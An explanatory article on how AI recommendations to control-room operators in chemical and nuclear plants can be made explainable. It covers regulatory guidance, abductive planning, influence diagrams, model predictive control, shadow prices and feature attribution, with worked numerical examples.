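CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives plants more direct advice. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published the guidance, which is voluntary.

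The agencies recommend that operators request clear documentation of how an AI system reached its output, and that plants use interpretable models where possible. But they say it is still unclear whether current explanation techniques are adequate for operational technology, because those techniques were designed to help AI developers understand their models. A plant following the guidance would therefore ask for explanations but not depend on them.

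The other checks in the guidance do not require the operator to understand the model. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to compare the AI's output with other evidence, such as a separate temperature or vibration sensor, or what a person can see and hear at the equipment. They want plants to know in which states a system tends to fail and how many false alarms it gives compared with real faults. Vendors should tell customers if they find signs that a product can give improper advice. For the methanol column, a second steam meter might help the operator more than a paragraph explaining why the program relies on the first one.

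The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. One reason they give is that a model can invent plausible but false information. Leaving the decision to the operator doesn't fully address this concern, because the operator could still base the decision on that information. The agencies also warn that reliance on AI can erode manual skills, a warning similar to Bainbridge's in 1983.

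When an AI system only makes recommendations, CISA and its partners propose sending them through the plant's existing change management process. That works well for a suggestion to replace a pump next month, but sending every small set-point adjustment through the same process would defeat the purpose of having an advisory system. A plant would therefore still need OSHA's distinction between advice inside approved limits and advice outside them.

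Japan's government takes a more quantitative approach. Its *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety*, first published in 2020 by the ministries for industry and labour and the national fire agency, distinguish the quality of the AI's output from the quality of its data and training. They divide output quality into avoiding risk and performing well.

One of their worked cases, predicting the wall thickness of pipes, shows why this matters. If the program overestimates the thickness of a corroded pipe, the plant may postpone a repair until the pipe leaks. If it underestimates the thickness, the plant pays for an unnecessary inspection. An average error would not distinguish between these mistakes, so a plant can instead set a strict limit on dangerous overestimates and a looser target for overall accuracy. Advice about steam could have two similar targets, one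 for how often it would take the column towards flooding and another for how much energy it saves. These figures would give an operator some of the evidence of reliability that a single explanation lacks.

### Nuclear control rooms

Nuclear plants have the clearest rule about who may act. In the US, only licensed operators may manipulate a reactor's controls, apart from trainees under supervision. A plant may depart from its licence conditions in an emergency if it must act immediately to protect the public and no adequate action within those conditions is apparent. At least a licensed senior operator must approve the departure. OSHA's rule lacks this emergency exception, which depends on the judgement of a named, qualified person. An AI recommendation could inform that judgement, but the licensed operator would still have to make it.

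The regulators' documents on AI are less specific. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's strategic plan for AI sorts systems by autonomy, from those that assist human decisions to those that act without supervision. In a joint paper from 2024, the American, British and Canadian regulators say that the care needed depends on both a system's autonomy and the consequences of failure. The consequences are important for advice because a program with no autonomy could still lead an operator to make a serious mistake.

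### The minutes an explanation costs

Engineers who assess a plant's safety count the operator as one of several layers of protection. Suppose the cooling on a vessel fails once in ten years. The operator, alerted by an alarm, fails at the usual assumed rate of one time in ten, and a relief valve fails one time in a hundred. If the layers are independent, a dangerous overpressure occurs with a frequency of

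0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

or once in 10,000 years. Without credit for the operator, it is once in 1,000 years.

To claim that credit, the engineers need a clear alarm, a written response, a trained operator and enough time. The alarm and response must also be independent of whatever caused the problem. If the program's bad advice caused the overpressure, the engineers can't credit an operator who relies on the same program to notice it. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industry, generally limits the credit for an alarm in the ordinary control system to a factor of ten.

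Making the response depend on an AI recommendation can invalidate that credit. If the operator errs one time in ten even with correct instructions, and the AI's instructions are right 97% of the time, the response succeeds with probability 0.90 × 0.97, or about 0.873. The failure rate is then 12.7%, above the claimed one in ten. Good advice might reduce the operator's own errors, but the engineers would have to show that it does.

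Then there is the time. If the vessel reaches its limit 30 minutes after the alarm, the operator needs 2 minutes to act and the vessel needs 8 to respond, only 20 minutes remain for working out what to do. In a handbook written for the US nuclear regulator in 1983, Swain and Guttmann estimated how often a control-room crew would fail to diagnose an abnormal event in the time available. Their central estimates are 10% for 10 minutes, 1% for 20 and 0.1% for 30. Between those points, the probability of failure after T minutes is roughly

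P = 10^(−T/10)

If an operator spends five of the 20 minutes studying an explanation, 15 remain for the rest of the diagnosis, and the estimate rises from 1% to about 3.2%. To break even, the explanation would have to make the rest of the diagnosis about three times as reliable, or ten times as reliable if it took ten minutes to study.

These figures come largely from expert judgement about nuclear crews, and reading a good explanation can help the operator diagnose the problem, so the five minutes are not entirely lost. But the harm from the delay grows quickly as time runs short. If the time left is below the minimum response time in the plant's safety standard, the engineers can't count the operator as a layer of protection and have to add an automatic trip or some other protection.

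## How can a system derive a procedure together with its reasons?

An explanation takes less of the operator's time if it is ready when the recommendation appears. It should also be faithful, meaning that it reports what produced the recommendation. A program can achieve both by building the procedure from statements a person can read, so that the steps of the computation are also the reasons. This works well for deciding which valve to move, but much less well for deciding how far to move it.

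### Reasoning backwards from a goal

*Translating MFM into FOL* (Motoura, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the idea with a tap and a pipe. One rule is that if the flow from the tap is high, the flow in the pipe is high. Another is that if the tap is closed and someone opens it, its flow becomes high. The goal is a high flow in the pipe. The planner looks for a rule whose "then" part matches the goal, makes the "if" part its new goal, and repeats this until it reaches an action that is possible now. The plan is to open the tap. The reason is the same chain of rules read forwards: opening the tap makes its flow high, which makes the flow in the pipe high.

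This is a form of abduction, which means reasoning from a result to something that would account for it. Yamamoto, Onishi and Tsuruoka (2018), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Abductive Planning*, define it as follows. Given background knowledge B and an observation O, find a hypothesis H such that

B and H together imply O, and B and H do not contradict each other.

In planning, O contains the present state and the goal, and the hypothesis H contains the actions that lead from that state to the goal. Several hypotheses usually qualify, so the planner scores them. Yamamoto and colleagues add the reward for completing the plan to the usual score for plausibility, because running a plant may require weighing safe operation against profit.

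Abduction can reach a wrong conclusion even when every rule is correct. In NEC's example, a wet lawn on a sunny morning suggests that the sprinkler was on, until you notice that the neighbours' lawns are wet too. A diagnosis reached this way is a best guess that another reading may overturn.

A second tap example shows the effect of a bad rule. The tap starts half open, and Motoura and colleagues add the condition that it can be opened only when closed. The planner therefore closes the tap and then opens it fully. This plan is correct under the rules, but a real tap doesn't need to be closed first. Someone who reads the chain can see which rule caused the extra step and delete that rule, whereas the instruction to close the tap would not explain the step by itself.

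### Tracing a change through a plant's functions

Multilevel Flow Modeling (MFM) attaches rules to kinds of function instead of individual pieces of equipment, which saves some of the time it would take to write separate rules for every pump and pipe in a plant. *An introduction to multilevel flow modeling* (Lind, 2011) describes a plant as a system of means that serve purposes. An MFM model is a diagram of the flows of mass and energy, built from a few functions such as sources, transports, storages, barriers and sinks. A tank is a storage, a pump is a transport and a closed valve is a barrier. One rule is that when a transport carries more out of a storage, the amount in the storage falls. The model also links the functions to the goals they serve.

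Gofuku, Inoue and Sugihara (2017), in *A technique to generate plausible counter-operation procedures for an emergency situation*, used MFM to compose procedures for emergencies that the written ones do not cover. They tried it on loss-of-coolant accidents in a pressurized water reactor. Song and Gofuku (2018), in *Planning of alternative countermeasures for a station blackout*, then applied the method to a boiling water reactor of the type at Fukushima that has lost its alternating-current power. Someone first marks the functions that the accident has disabled. The planner starts from the goal of removing more heat from the core and works backwards:

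1. More heat must pass from the fuel to the cooling water.
2. For that, the water must hold less heat, and adding cold water would achieve this.
3. Opening the low-pressure injection valve lets water in.
4. The valve needs a supply of water, so the operator must open the valve from the make-up water system and start its pump.
5. The reactor must also be at low pressure. Letting steam out through the safety relief valves lowers it.

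The planner puts the actions it finds last at the beginning of the procedure. The finished procedure is to open the relief valves, start the make-up pump, open the make-up valve and then open the injection valve. Each step comes with a reason. For example, the operator opens the relief valves because the pressure in the reactor would otherwise keep the water out.

The make-up system was built for other purposes, and the planner found it only because the rules connect its flow to the core. The planner also composed procedures that inject water with the fire-protection pump, as the staff at Fukushima did. An operator working from a list of approved emergency systems might not think of using either.

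The planner composed five procedures. Four inject water, and the fifth only opens the relief valves. Escaping steam does carry heat away, as the reasoning assumes, but the steam comes from the water covering the fuel, and this procedure does not replace that water. An operator could therefore confirm every reason given for the procedure and still uncover the core by following it. The model includes the goal of maintaining the water level, but Song and Gofuku class it as a goal of normal operation and switch it off for the blackout. They warn that their method derives procedures from their intended effects and leaves harmful effects implicit, so a person must still evaluate each plan.

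Running the rules forwards from each step would reveal some of these side effects. *Functional Information of System Components* describes a way to do this for steps in a simplified emergency procedure. The method shows which components a step influences and how the plant will behave afterwards, information that most computerised procedures leave out.

MFM also uses only states such as high and low, so it can't predict how long a tank of water will last or which of two opposing effects will be stronger. If a plan for the methanol column raises both the steam and the reflux, for example, rules about "more" and "less" do not show which change has the larger effect on purity.

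The models are hard to build, too. Lind (2017) examined two strategies for building them and judged them inefficient and error-prone. He then tried to extract the knowledge from engineering documents. The main difficulty with this is that designers often do not write down their intentions.

### The NEC and AIST system

Kubosawa and colleagues wanted procedures with actual numbers, so they divided the work. Rules choose which components to manipulate and in what order, and reinforcement learning in a simulator finds the values. Their design has five stages:

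1. Engineers write down rules about the plant, set up a fault in the simulator and define a reward.
2. The simulator reproduces the fault.
3. A planner derives the sequence of components to manipulate. It also produces an explanation that contains the chain of reasoning, the rules it used and the matching parts of the reference documents.
4. The learning program tries out values for each step until its reward is high enough.
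5. The operator reads the explanation and decides whether to adopt the procedure.

The references to documents are important because the operator can look them up. In the 2018 interview *Logical Thinking AI that interprets the result logically with reasons*, an NEC manager contrasts a bare instruction to close valves A and B with one that cites pages in the operating manual. He traces the idea to the expert systems of the 1980s, which tried to reproduce experts' decisions but needed too much computation for large plants.

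Kubosawa and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate from ethylene, acetic acid and oxygen. Its raw materials meet in a vaporizer, whose pressure should stay at 0.784 in the simulator's units. The fault is a sudden rise in the ethylene supply pressure to 120% of normal. From the rules and the plant's layout, an explanation might read:

> The flowmeter on the ethylene line reads high, which a rise in supply pressure would explain. The extra ethylene raises the pressure in the vaporizer. Controller PC130 regulates that pressure by moving valve PCV101. Therefore, change the set point of PC130.

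This is a reconstruction, since the researchers give examples of rules but no finished explanation.

The learning program then had to find the set points. Each simulated run lasted 30 minutes. Once a minute, the program read seven sensor values, chose a new set point and received a reward of

max(0, 1 − 50|s − 0.784|)

where s is the vaporizer pressure. At exactly 0.784, the reward is 1. At 0.774 it is 0.5, and at 0.764 or below it is 0. A perfect run would earn 30.

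After training, the program brought the pressure back to normal within a few minutes, whereas under standard PID control it did not settle during the 30 minutes. The program kept the PID controller and changed its set point, which presumably stayed fixed in the comparison run. It may have lowered the set point below 0.784 for a while, so that the controller closed the valve further, and then restored it, much as operators do during grade changes. The experiment does not show whether a skilled operator or a better-tuned PID controller would have done as well.

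In a harder version, the supply pressure changed to between 90% and 120% of normal, either at once or over up to 30 minutes, and the procedure began up to an hour later. The reward tended to rise during training, so the program was learning to handle varied faults. But the researchers don't compare the program with PID control for this version.

The explanation was the least tested part. Because the researchers did the planning by hand, it was their own reasoning that picked PC130.

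NEC's journal article, by contrast, says the AI's logical reasoning identified the valve from the operating manual and piping diagram. It cites the conference paper by Kubosawa and colleagues but doesn't mention any step done by people. The article may describe a later version with a working planner, but if it describes the original experiment, it credits the software with something people did.

The article also reports that the learning program could not complete its training when it had to control all 31 valves, but finished in a few hours when it controlled only one. Even if each valve could only open a little, close a little or stay put, 31 valves would allow more than 600 trillion combinations at every step, compared with three for one valve. Knowing which valve to move therefore made the learning practical, and it would have done so equally if an engineer had identified the valve.

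By 2018, Yamamoto and colleagues had combined an automatic planner with reinforcement learning and given the planner 125 handwritten rules. The planner produced a graph showing how it had inferred each plan, and the combined system earned much more reward than learning without a planner. However, they tested it in a grid world based on the video game Minecraft. The published evidence therefore shows automatically generated reasons in a game and learned set points in a simulated plant, but not both together in a plant.

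### Weighing possible faults and their costs

A plain if-then rule has no way to express that a diagnosis is 80% likely. The influence diagram, the network of variables, failures, decisions and costs behind the formaldehyde system, does. For each action aᵢ, the program computes the expected utility

EU(aᵢ) = Σⱼ U(aᵢ, hⱼ) P(hⱼ | ε)

Here the hⱼ are the possible states of the plant, P(hⱼ | ε) is the probability of state hⱼ given the readings ε, and U(aᵢ, hⱼ) is the value of taking action aᵢ in that state. The program recommends the action with the highest total.

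Suppose the nitrogen flow into a methanol tank is too low, and the pressure in the tank is falling. The readings make it 80% likely that the automatic control has failed and 20% likely that the nitrogen source has. The operator can set the flow by hand, which costs $1,000 if the control has failed, but $100,000 in expected damage if the source has. Switching to the backup source costs $10,000 either way. With these invented figures, the expected utilities are

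by hand: −(0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 100,000) = −$20,800

backup: −$10,000

The program recommends the backup even though the fault that requires it is the less likely one. An operator who saw only the diagnosis, "control failure, 80%", would be baffled. The full calculation shows the reason and what the operator could dispute. For example, if the damage would really be $40,000, setting the flow by hand would cost $8,800 on average and be the better choice.

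Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, explain how their program finds the fault in the first place. It looks for readings that do not fit together, using the measure

conf(ε) = log [P(ε₁) × P(ε₂) × … / P(ε)]

The numerator is how often the readings would occur together if they were unrelated, and the denominator is how often they would occur together according to the model. A positive value signals a conflict.

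For example, suppose the control is in automatic mode 90% of the time and the nitrogen flow is low 10% of the time, but the model expects both together only 1% of the time. The measure is log(0.09 / 0.01), or about 2.2, so something is wrong. Then add a control failure with a probability of 1%, and suppose that all three occur together 0.9% of the time. The measure becomes log(0.0009 / 0.009), or about −2.3. The failure resolves the conflict, and its probability rises from 1% to 90% given the readings. The program can show the operator which two readings conflict and which fault would explain the conflict.

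The diagram is dynamic because it contains a copy of the network for each of the next ten minutes. The predicted pressure for one minute feeds into the calculation for the next, so the program can compare actions by their predicted effects over the ten minutes.

In one scenario, the program detected a control failure and recommended switching off automatic mode and setting the nitrogen flow to between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. The separately trained network proposed 5.6, which the screen could show because it was within that range. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, describe this check as a safety barrier around a black box. In another scenario, the nitrogen source had failed, but the program first diagnosed a control failure. Ten seconds later the flow was still too low, so the program revised its diagnosis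 and recommended the backup.

The team derived many of the required probabilities from physical equations and set the cost of a tank explosion at about $1 million. For the third scenario, an overheating reactor, they judged it infeasible to model the whole process, so they built a smaller model for that scenario alone.

### Tuning a recipe that people can read

Many batch processes already follow a readable recipe. A recipe for a simple tank might be to start the feed pump at a certain rate, wait until the level reaches a certain height, stop the pump, wait, and open the outlet. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) keeps the steps that experts wrote and lets a trained network fill in the numbers.

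They tested this on a simulated industrial reactor that makes a polymer. Its recipe has three phases and 14 numbers, including how quickly to increase the feed, which temperature to hold, how strongly the temperature controller reacts and when to end a phase. They compared the tuned recipe with a fixed one, with MPC that had an exact model of the reactor, and with ordinary reinforcement learning that controlled the feed and cooling directly.

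Ordinary reinforcement learning did badly. Only 58 of the 288 trained programs finished all 50 test batches within the five-hour limit. The best one exceeded a process limit 1.54% of the time and was slower on average than the fixed recipe. Model predictive control (MPC) was the fastest. The tuned recipes finished more than an hour sooner than the fixed recipe and broke no limits. Fifty batches without a violation are encouraging, but they were all simulated, and the result is statistically compatible with a failure in up to about 6% of batches.

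The recipe network sets all of a phase's numbers before the phase begins, so the operator can see what comes next, whereas an ordinary trained network gives only the next move. The operator can compare the numbers with those from earlier batches and would probably notice a feed ramp twice as steep as usual. A change to the controller's gain, which determines how strongly it reacts, would be harder to judge.

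The format also suits advance approval, and Brandner and Lucia assume that experts have certified a safe range for the numbers. But the recipe makes the instruction readable without giving a reason for it, and explains its numbers no better than the NEC and AIST system does.

### When the knowledge is wrong or incomplete

A faithful explanation can still be false, because a program that follows a wrong rule will accurately report having followed it. A rule can also be right in one situation and wrong in another. For example, a rule that infers the methanol's purity from the column's temperature could mislead during a start-up.

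The advantage of readable knowledge is that people can find its mistakes. In their description of the tank model, Mietkiewicz and colleagues give the molecular mass of methanol as 28, but it is 32. The calculation does need 28, which is the molecular mass of nitrogen, the gas in the tank, so the value is only mislabelled. They also give the temperature as 298 degrees Celsius where the formula needs 298 kelvin, about 25 °C. More seriously, they state that the risk rises with pressure, and then that an explosion becomes inevitable when the pressure falls below a critical threshold. Low pressure would make the tank implode rather than explode.

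These mistakes may be in the writing rather than the software. Anyone who knows some chemistry can find them in a few minutes of reading, whereas a similar error spread across the weights of a neural network would be almost impossible to find that way. The engineers who review the system before installation still need to do that reading.

*OperAItor* (2026), a recent system for handling faults in chemical processes, stores knowledge about a plant in a graph of 680 items and 1,157 relations. The graph includes 22 alarms, 11 protective interlocks and 16 types of fault, each linked to symptoms or equipment. Either a conventional planner or a language model can use this evidence to propose actions with reasons, but neither can send commands to the plant. The graph also records the requested signal separately from the signal that reached the equipment. Simple rules commonly miss this difference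 and assume that a valve commanded to open has opened. A type of fault missing from the graph would be harder to notice, because the planner might produce a plausible explanation based on the most similar type it includes.

Restricting a language model to such a graph does not solve this problem. In *Automating Cause-Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (2026), a model wrote explanations for operators from table rows that contained only a fault, the equipment concerned and the required action. A qualitative evaluation found no invented equipment or failures. But if a row is incorrect, a model restricted in this way will still turn it into a fluent explanation.

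### Reasons for the valve but not for the amount

In the vinyl acetate experiment, the rules identify the set point of PC130 as the one to change, and the network then chooses its value. The explanation would be the same whether the network chose 0.78 or 0.70, so it cannot help the operator tell a good value from a bad one.

In the earlier methanol column example, the operator's check passed 95% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice. If half of the wrong advice names the right valve but the wrong amount, the explanation looks as convincing for these errors as for right advice, so 95% of them pass. The check then passes about 52% of all wrong advice, well above the roughly 31% at which refusing becomes the better choice. The check would be good enough only if errors in the amount made up less than about a quarter of all errors.

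A range of values can rule out gross errors. The influence diagram supplies such a range, and NEC (2018) announced that its system searches for values close to the conditions in the manuals. But the range is wide, since 7 cubic metres of nitrogen an hour is 75% more than 4, and the diagram doesn't show why 5.6 is better than either.

The learning program chose this value because it led to the highest reward the program could find, which is a reason of sorts. The operator could at least examine how the engineers defined that reward. In the vinyl acetate case, it covers only the vaporizer pressure, with no penalty for abrupt changes or for effects elsewhere in the plant. It also counts every pressure more than 0.02 from the target as equally bad in any given minute, although an operator would care a great deal whether the pressure was 0.03 away or 0.3.

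Experienced operators can't always justify an amount either. In NEC's interview, the manager cites the effect of turning a valve as an example of expert knowledge that a manual can't capture. Operators often deal with this by moving the valve part of the way and watching what happens. This works for a set point they can adjust again a minute later, where the missing reason may do little harm, but not for a step they can't undo, such as adding a whole charge of a reactive chemical.

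## How can the advice of a controller or a trained network be explained afterwards?

Most programs that recommend amounts search for the best numbers instead of applying readable rules, so a separate calculation has to supply any reason. This is called a post hoc explanation, because it is produced after another method has computed the recommendation. Model predictive control (MPC) is the oldest case in process plants. It should also be easy to explain, because engineers write down its model, goal and limits, yet operators still sometimes switch it off when it is working properly.

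### Correct moves that look like faults

According to Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues in *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (2015), an operator may turn MPC off each time its moves make no sense, and may then leave it off for the rest of the shift. Their example is a paper machine that dries the sheet with steam in two sections and has a moisture measurement for each. A disturbance makes the paper too wet at both points. If each section has its own control loop, the first moisture returns to its set point, but the second section reaches its steam limit and the paper there stays too wet.

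An MPC program controls both drying sections together. When the second section reaches its limit, the program dries the paper more than necessary in the first, which brings the moisture after the second closer to its target. Some operators understand this immediately, but the controller seems to have overreacted in the first section to others who are used to separate control loops.

A controller may also make a move for reasons outside the operator's part of the plant. Garg and Srinivasan (2024), in *Potential for Explainability in Industrially Deployed MPC*, describe an upstream operator whose controller accounts for downstream variables. If the operator mistakes the move for a malfunction and switches to manual control, operating costs and the operator's workload increase.

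Nobody seems to know how often this happens. *Enhancing Understanding of MPC Control Actions through Explainable AI Approaches* (Pathak, Garg and Srinivasan, 2024) refers to numerous reported instances, but *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control* (Ranjan and Kaisare, 2020) notes that few studies have measured operators' difficulties with MPC. Most of the evidence comes from the experience of people who design and install controllers, and they may be inclined to think the controller was right.

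In *Switching off*, Boder, a consultant with 39 years in the business, often sides with operators who switch a controller off. He agrees that some do it because nobody trained them or because they prefer to run the unit themselves. But switching it off may be good sense when the controller lacks a limit that the operators care about, its model no longer matches the plant, or an engineer has set its priorities badly.

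Operators can also cause the trouble without realising it. On one refinery's catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, operators gradually tightened most of the limits until the optimiser could no longer adjust the process. They then switched it off and left it off. Boder says this clamping of limits is the most common problem he has seen with such controllers. A few sites prevent it by locking some of the limits, but this also stops good operators from using their judgement.

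An explanation of an MPC move therefore has to help the operator tell a clever move from one caused by a bad model or a recently tightened limit. If explanations made every move look sensible, operators who had been underusing the controller would start relying on it too much.

### Naming the limit that stops the controller

Suppose an MPC program runs the methanol column and chooses the feed F and the reflux R, both in tonnes an hour. Each tonne of feed earns $3, and each tonne of reflux costs $1 because the reboiler has to boil it again. The program maximises

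3F − R

subject to two limits:

F ≤ 2R (with less reflux than this, the methanol is not pure enough)

F + R ≤ 90 (the condenser cannot cool more than this)

The best settings are F = 60 and R = 30, which earn $150 an hour. On a hot day, the cooling water is warmer and the second limit falls to 81, so the program moves to F = 54 and R = 27, which earn $135. The operator sees the controller cut the feed by 10% even though the product is on specification.

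Both limits are active, meaning the solution sits exactly on them. The shadow price of an active limit is how much the goal would improve if the limit were one unit looser. For the condenser, it is (150 − 135) / 9, or 5/3. One more tonne an hour of condenser capacity would allow 2/3 of a tonne more feed and 1/3 of a tonne more reflux, which would improve the goal by 3 × 2/3 − 1/3 = 5/3.

A good explanation could be as short as "the condenser is at its limit of 81, and each extra tonne of capacity would be worth $1.67 an hour." The operator can then check the cooling-water temperature, ask whether 81 is the right figure, or start another cooling fan. The explanation is also faithful, because this limit is what changed the answer.

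It also gives a reason for the amount, which the rules behind the vinyl acetate procedure could not do. If the operator asks why the program doesn't keep the feed at 60, it is because the condenser would then leave room for only 21 tonnes of reflux, enough to purify 42 tonnes of feed. The operator could instead leave the reflux at 30 and cut only the feed, which would have to fall to 51, but this earns $123 an hour, $12 less than the program's choice.

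However, if the column needs more reflux than the model assumes, naming the active limits will not reveal the error. The price also applies only until another limit becomes active. If the feed pump can deliver no more than 66 tonnes an hour, condenser capacity beyond 99 adds no value. Showing a price beside a limit could also tempt someone to loosen it, which is fine for a cautious operating margin but not for an approved safety limit.

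Even simple questions about a large controller's actions are hard to answer. In many refineries, an optimiser called a linear program (LP) first calculates the most profitable steady state, and model predictive control (MPC) then moves the plant there. Siang and O'Connor (2025) report in *Explainable LP-MPC* that staff search through large static tables to answer questions such as "why is the LP cutting feed rate?" The answer can change from one minute to the next, because a small disturbance can make a different set of limits active.

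They propose pairing each active limit with the one adjustable variable that mainly enforces it. To do this, they split each shadow price into a contribution from each variable. For the column, the contributions are:

| | Purity limit | Condenser limit |
|---|---|---|
| Feed | 1 | 2 |
| Reflux | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Shadow price | 4/3 | 5/3 |

Loosening the condenser limit by one unit allows more feed, worth $2, but requires more reflux, which costs $0.33. The feed makes the largest contribution to both limits, but each variable can be paired with only one limit. The method therefore divides the contributions to each limit by the largest of them and picks the pairing with the highest total. Pairing feed with the condenser and reflux with purity scores 1 + 1/3, while the opposite pairing scores 1 − 1/6. So the condenser is limiting the feed and the purity requirement is setting the reflux, which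 is probably how an experienced operator would put it.

The controller solves for both variables at once, so it does not make any pairings itself. Suppose an engineer had entered the cost of reflux with the wrong sign, so that each tonne seemed to earn $1. The best settings would still be 60 and 30, but the pairing would flip. This might help an engineer find the mistake, but an operator would see the explanation change while the plant stayed the same. Siang and O'Connor acknowledge that these pairings have no accepted ground truth.

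The paper applies the method to 200 days of minute-by-minute data from an industrial controller with 30 adjustable variables and 63 controlled ones. Each adjustable variable spent more than 99% of the time in its three most common states, so an unusual state would stand out. In a distillation column, for example, the steam normally pairs with the purity of the bottom product. If it instead pairs with the pressure drop across the column, the column may be starting to flood, and the operator can see why the controller is cutting steam. Someone who knows the designers' intentions first has to specify which pairings are normal. The paper doesn't test whether operators leave the controller on more often when they can see the pairings.

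### Limits the plant has not reached yet

MPC often acts well before the process reaches a limit. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) gives the example of a greenhouse at 22 °C with a maximum of 25 °C. The current temperature does not explain why the controller starts cooling. It does so because it predicts 28 °C three steps later, when the sun will be stronger.

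One method considers possible reasons in a fixed order, beginning with active safety limits. It uses shadow prices, a map of physical causes and effects, and patterns in past data. It also recalculates the forecast without the action to see whether a limit would be broken. A language model then writes the explanation. In one case, the controller turned on the greenhouse heating at 05:30, and the explanation was that the temperature would otherwise fall to 17.5 °C by 10:30, below the minimum of 18 °C. LIME, a common method that fits a simple model to a program's behaviour around one decision, showed only that it was cold inside and outside.

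The measured advantage is smaller on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used as a benchmark since 1993. Naagarajan and colleagues scored explanations from 0 to 1 by how well they matched answers written by people. Their method scored 0.406, LIME 0.356 and SHAP, another common method, 0.308. Leaving out the patterns in past data raised the method's score to 0.415, so that part did not help here. They report that tuning the method to a particular application raises its score to about 0.88.

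Naagarajan and colleagues tried their method in three applications, and experts rated the explanations 3.08 out of 5 for usefulness on average. The experts agreed only weakly with each other, especially about accuracy. The researchers leave tests with working operators for later.

### Displays for MPC

A plant can also show the limits and the controller's goals directly on the screen and let the operator work out the reason. In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) began with a cognitive task analysis, a study of what operators need to know and decide. They found that the existing displays, tables of numbers spread over several pages, did not properly support operators in monitoring the controller, adjusting it or diagnosing problems.

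The slides for MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nuclear and Process Control Plants* reproduce some of these displays from a refinery, where a typical controller has 20 to 30 controlled variables and 6 to 8 that it can adjust. The page for a single temperature has about 30 fields, including a "linear objective coefficient" of −1.00, which means the controller is set to raise the temperature as high as it can. An operator who doesn't know this will see the temperature drift upwards for no apparent reason.

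The redesign, called the MPC Elucidator, replaced much of this with pictures. An overview shows alerts and the state of every variable. Each variable has a small gauge showing its current value, the limits set by operators and the wider limits set by engineers. Marks on the gauge show whether the controller is maximising the variable, minimising it or returning it to a resting value, and whether a valve has reached the end of its range. Graphs show the recent history of the variable and the optimisation, and a what-if function lets the operator preview a change.

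These are sensible answers to the problems operators report. The gauge would show both a clamped limit and a variable that the controller is pushing on purpose. Guerlain and colleagues call the work a case study and conclude that good design can improve understanding of the automation. In their summary, they mention no controlled comparison of operators' decisions with the old and new displays.

Tables are still used to explain what a controller does. *Data Visualization for Large-Scale Model Predictive Control* (Elnawawi, 2020) describes the controller of a catalytic cracker in Burnaby, Canada, which has 44 inputs and 64 outputs, so the table of each input's effect on each output has 2,816 cells. A reader can look up the direct effect of one valve, but the controller will respond by moving other valves, and their effects are in other columns. *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial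 Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers* (Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues, 2022) presents interactive displays of the controllers' limits and demonstrates them on several industrial examples. *Data Visualization for Large-Scale, Industrial Model Predictive Controllers* (Lim, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2023) still describes the industry's tools as awkward and static, and recommends interactive heat maps.

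Ranjan and Kaisare's test bed, at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, could provide the missing measurements. It simulates two reactors and a separator. An MPC program sets their temperatures, and ordinary control loops carry out its instructions. The researchers can introduce faults, including faults in the automation, so the right response may be to leave the controller on or to override it. The system logs every keystroke and mouse movement and can record eye movements and brain activity. Its MPC screen is a table, which would make a good baseline for testing something like the Elucidator.

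### Dividing a recommendation among the sensors

A trained neural network has no list of active limits to display. One way to explain its advice is to train a second, readable model, such as a decision tree, to imitate it. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, lists 34 works of this kind among more than 250 on explaining programs trained by trial and error. But the explanation then describes how the tree reaches the recommendation, which may differ from how the network does. The tree may match the network in familiar conditions but not in rare ones, such as a difficult start-up.

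Feature attribution keeps the original network and divides its output into shares credited to each input. Suppose a network recommends how far to open the cooling-water valve on the column's condenser. With usual readings of 80 °C and 1.0 bar, it recommends 50%. Today the readings are 88 °C and 1.3 bar, and it recommends 70%. Feature attribution calculates how much of the extra 20 points to credit to each reading.

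The usual answer comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its members. The share of reading j is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S and j) − f(S)]

Here n is the number of readings, and the sum runs over every set S of readings other than j, including the empty set. |S| is the number of readings in S, and f(S) is the network's output when it is given today's values for only those readings. The method adds the readings one at a time in every possible order and averages how much the output changes when j is added.

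The output is 50 with neither of today's readings, 58 with the temperature alone, 54 with the pressure alone, and 70 with both. The temperature adds 8 if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 12. The pressure adds 4 or 12, so its share is 8. The two shares add up to 20, which is the rise from 50 to 70.

The screen might show "temperature +12, pressure +8". This is correct but easy to misread. Suppose the operator discovers that the thermometer is faulty and the real temperature is 80 °C. The operator might subtract 12 from 70 and expect the network to recommend 58%, but it would recommend 54%. This is because 8 of the 20 points appear only when both readings are high, and the method splits those 8 equally between them.

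With many sensors, the calculation is too large to do exactly. The Tennessee Eastman process has 53 variables and therefore about nine quadrillion possible sets, so SHAP, the most common software for this, has to approximate the shares. A network normally can't run with a reading missing, so the software fills the gap with values from a background set of examples. The choice of examples affects the shares.

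### Gradient methods

A gradient measures how much the output would change if one reading changed slightly. It is quick to compute for a neural network. Suppose that between its usual and present readings, the cooling-water network happens to follow the formula

f = 50 + 8t + 4p + 8tp

where t and p rise from 0 at the usual temperature and pressure to 1 at today's. This matches all four outputs above. At today's readings, the gradients are 16 for temperature and 12 for pressure. The temperature is therefore the more sensitive of the two, but the gradients add up to 28 and do not account for the 20 points.

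Gradients can also be badly misleading when a recommendation has reached its limit. If the column is so hot that the network recommends opening the valve fully, one more degree doesn't change the recommendation, so the gradient for temperature is zero even though temperature is the only reason for the advice.

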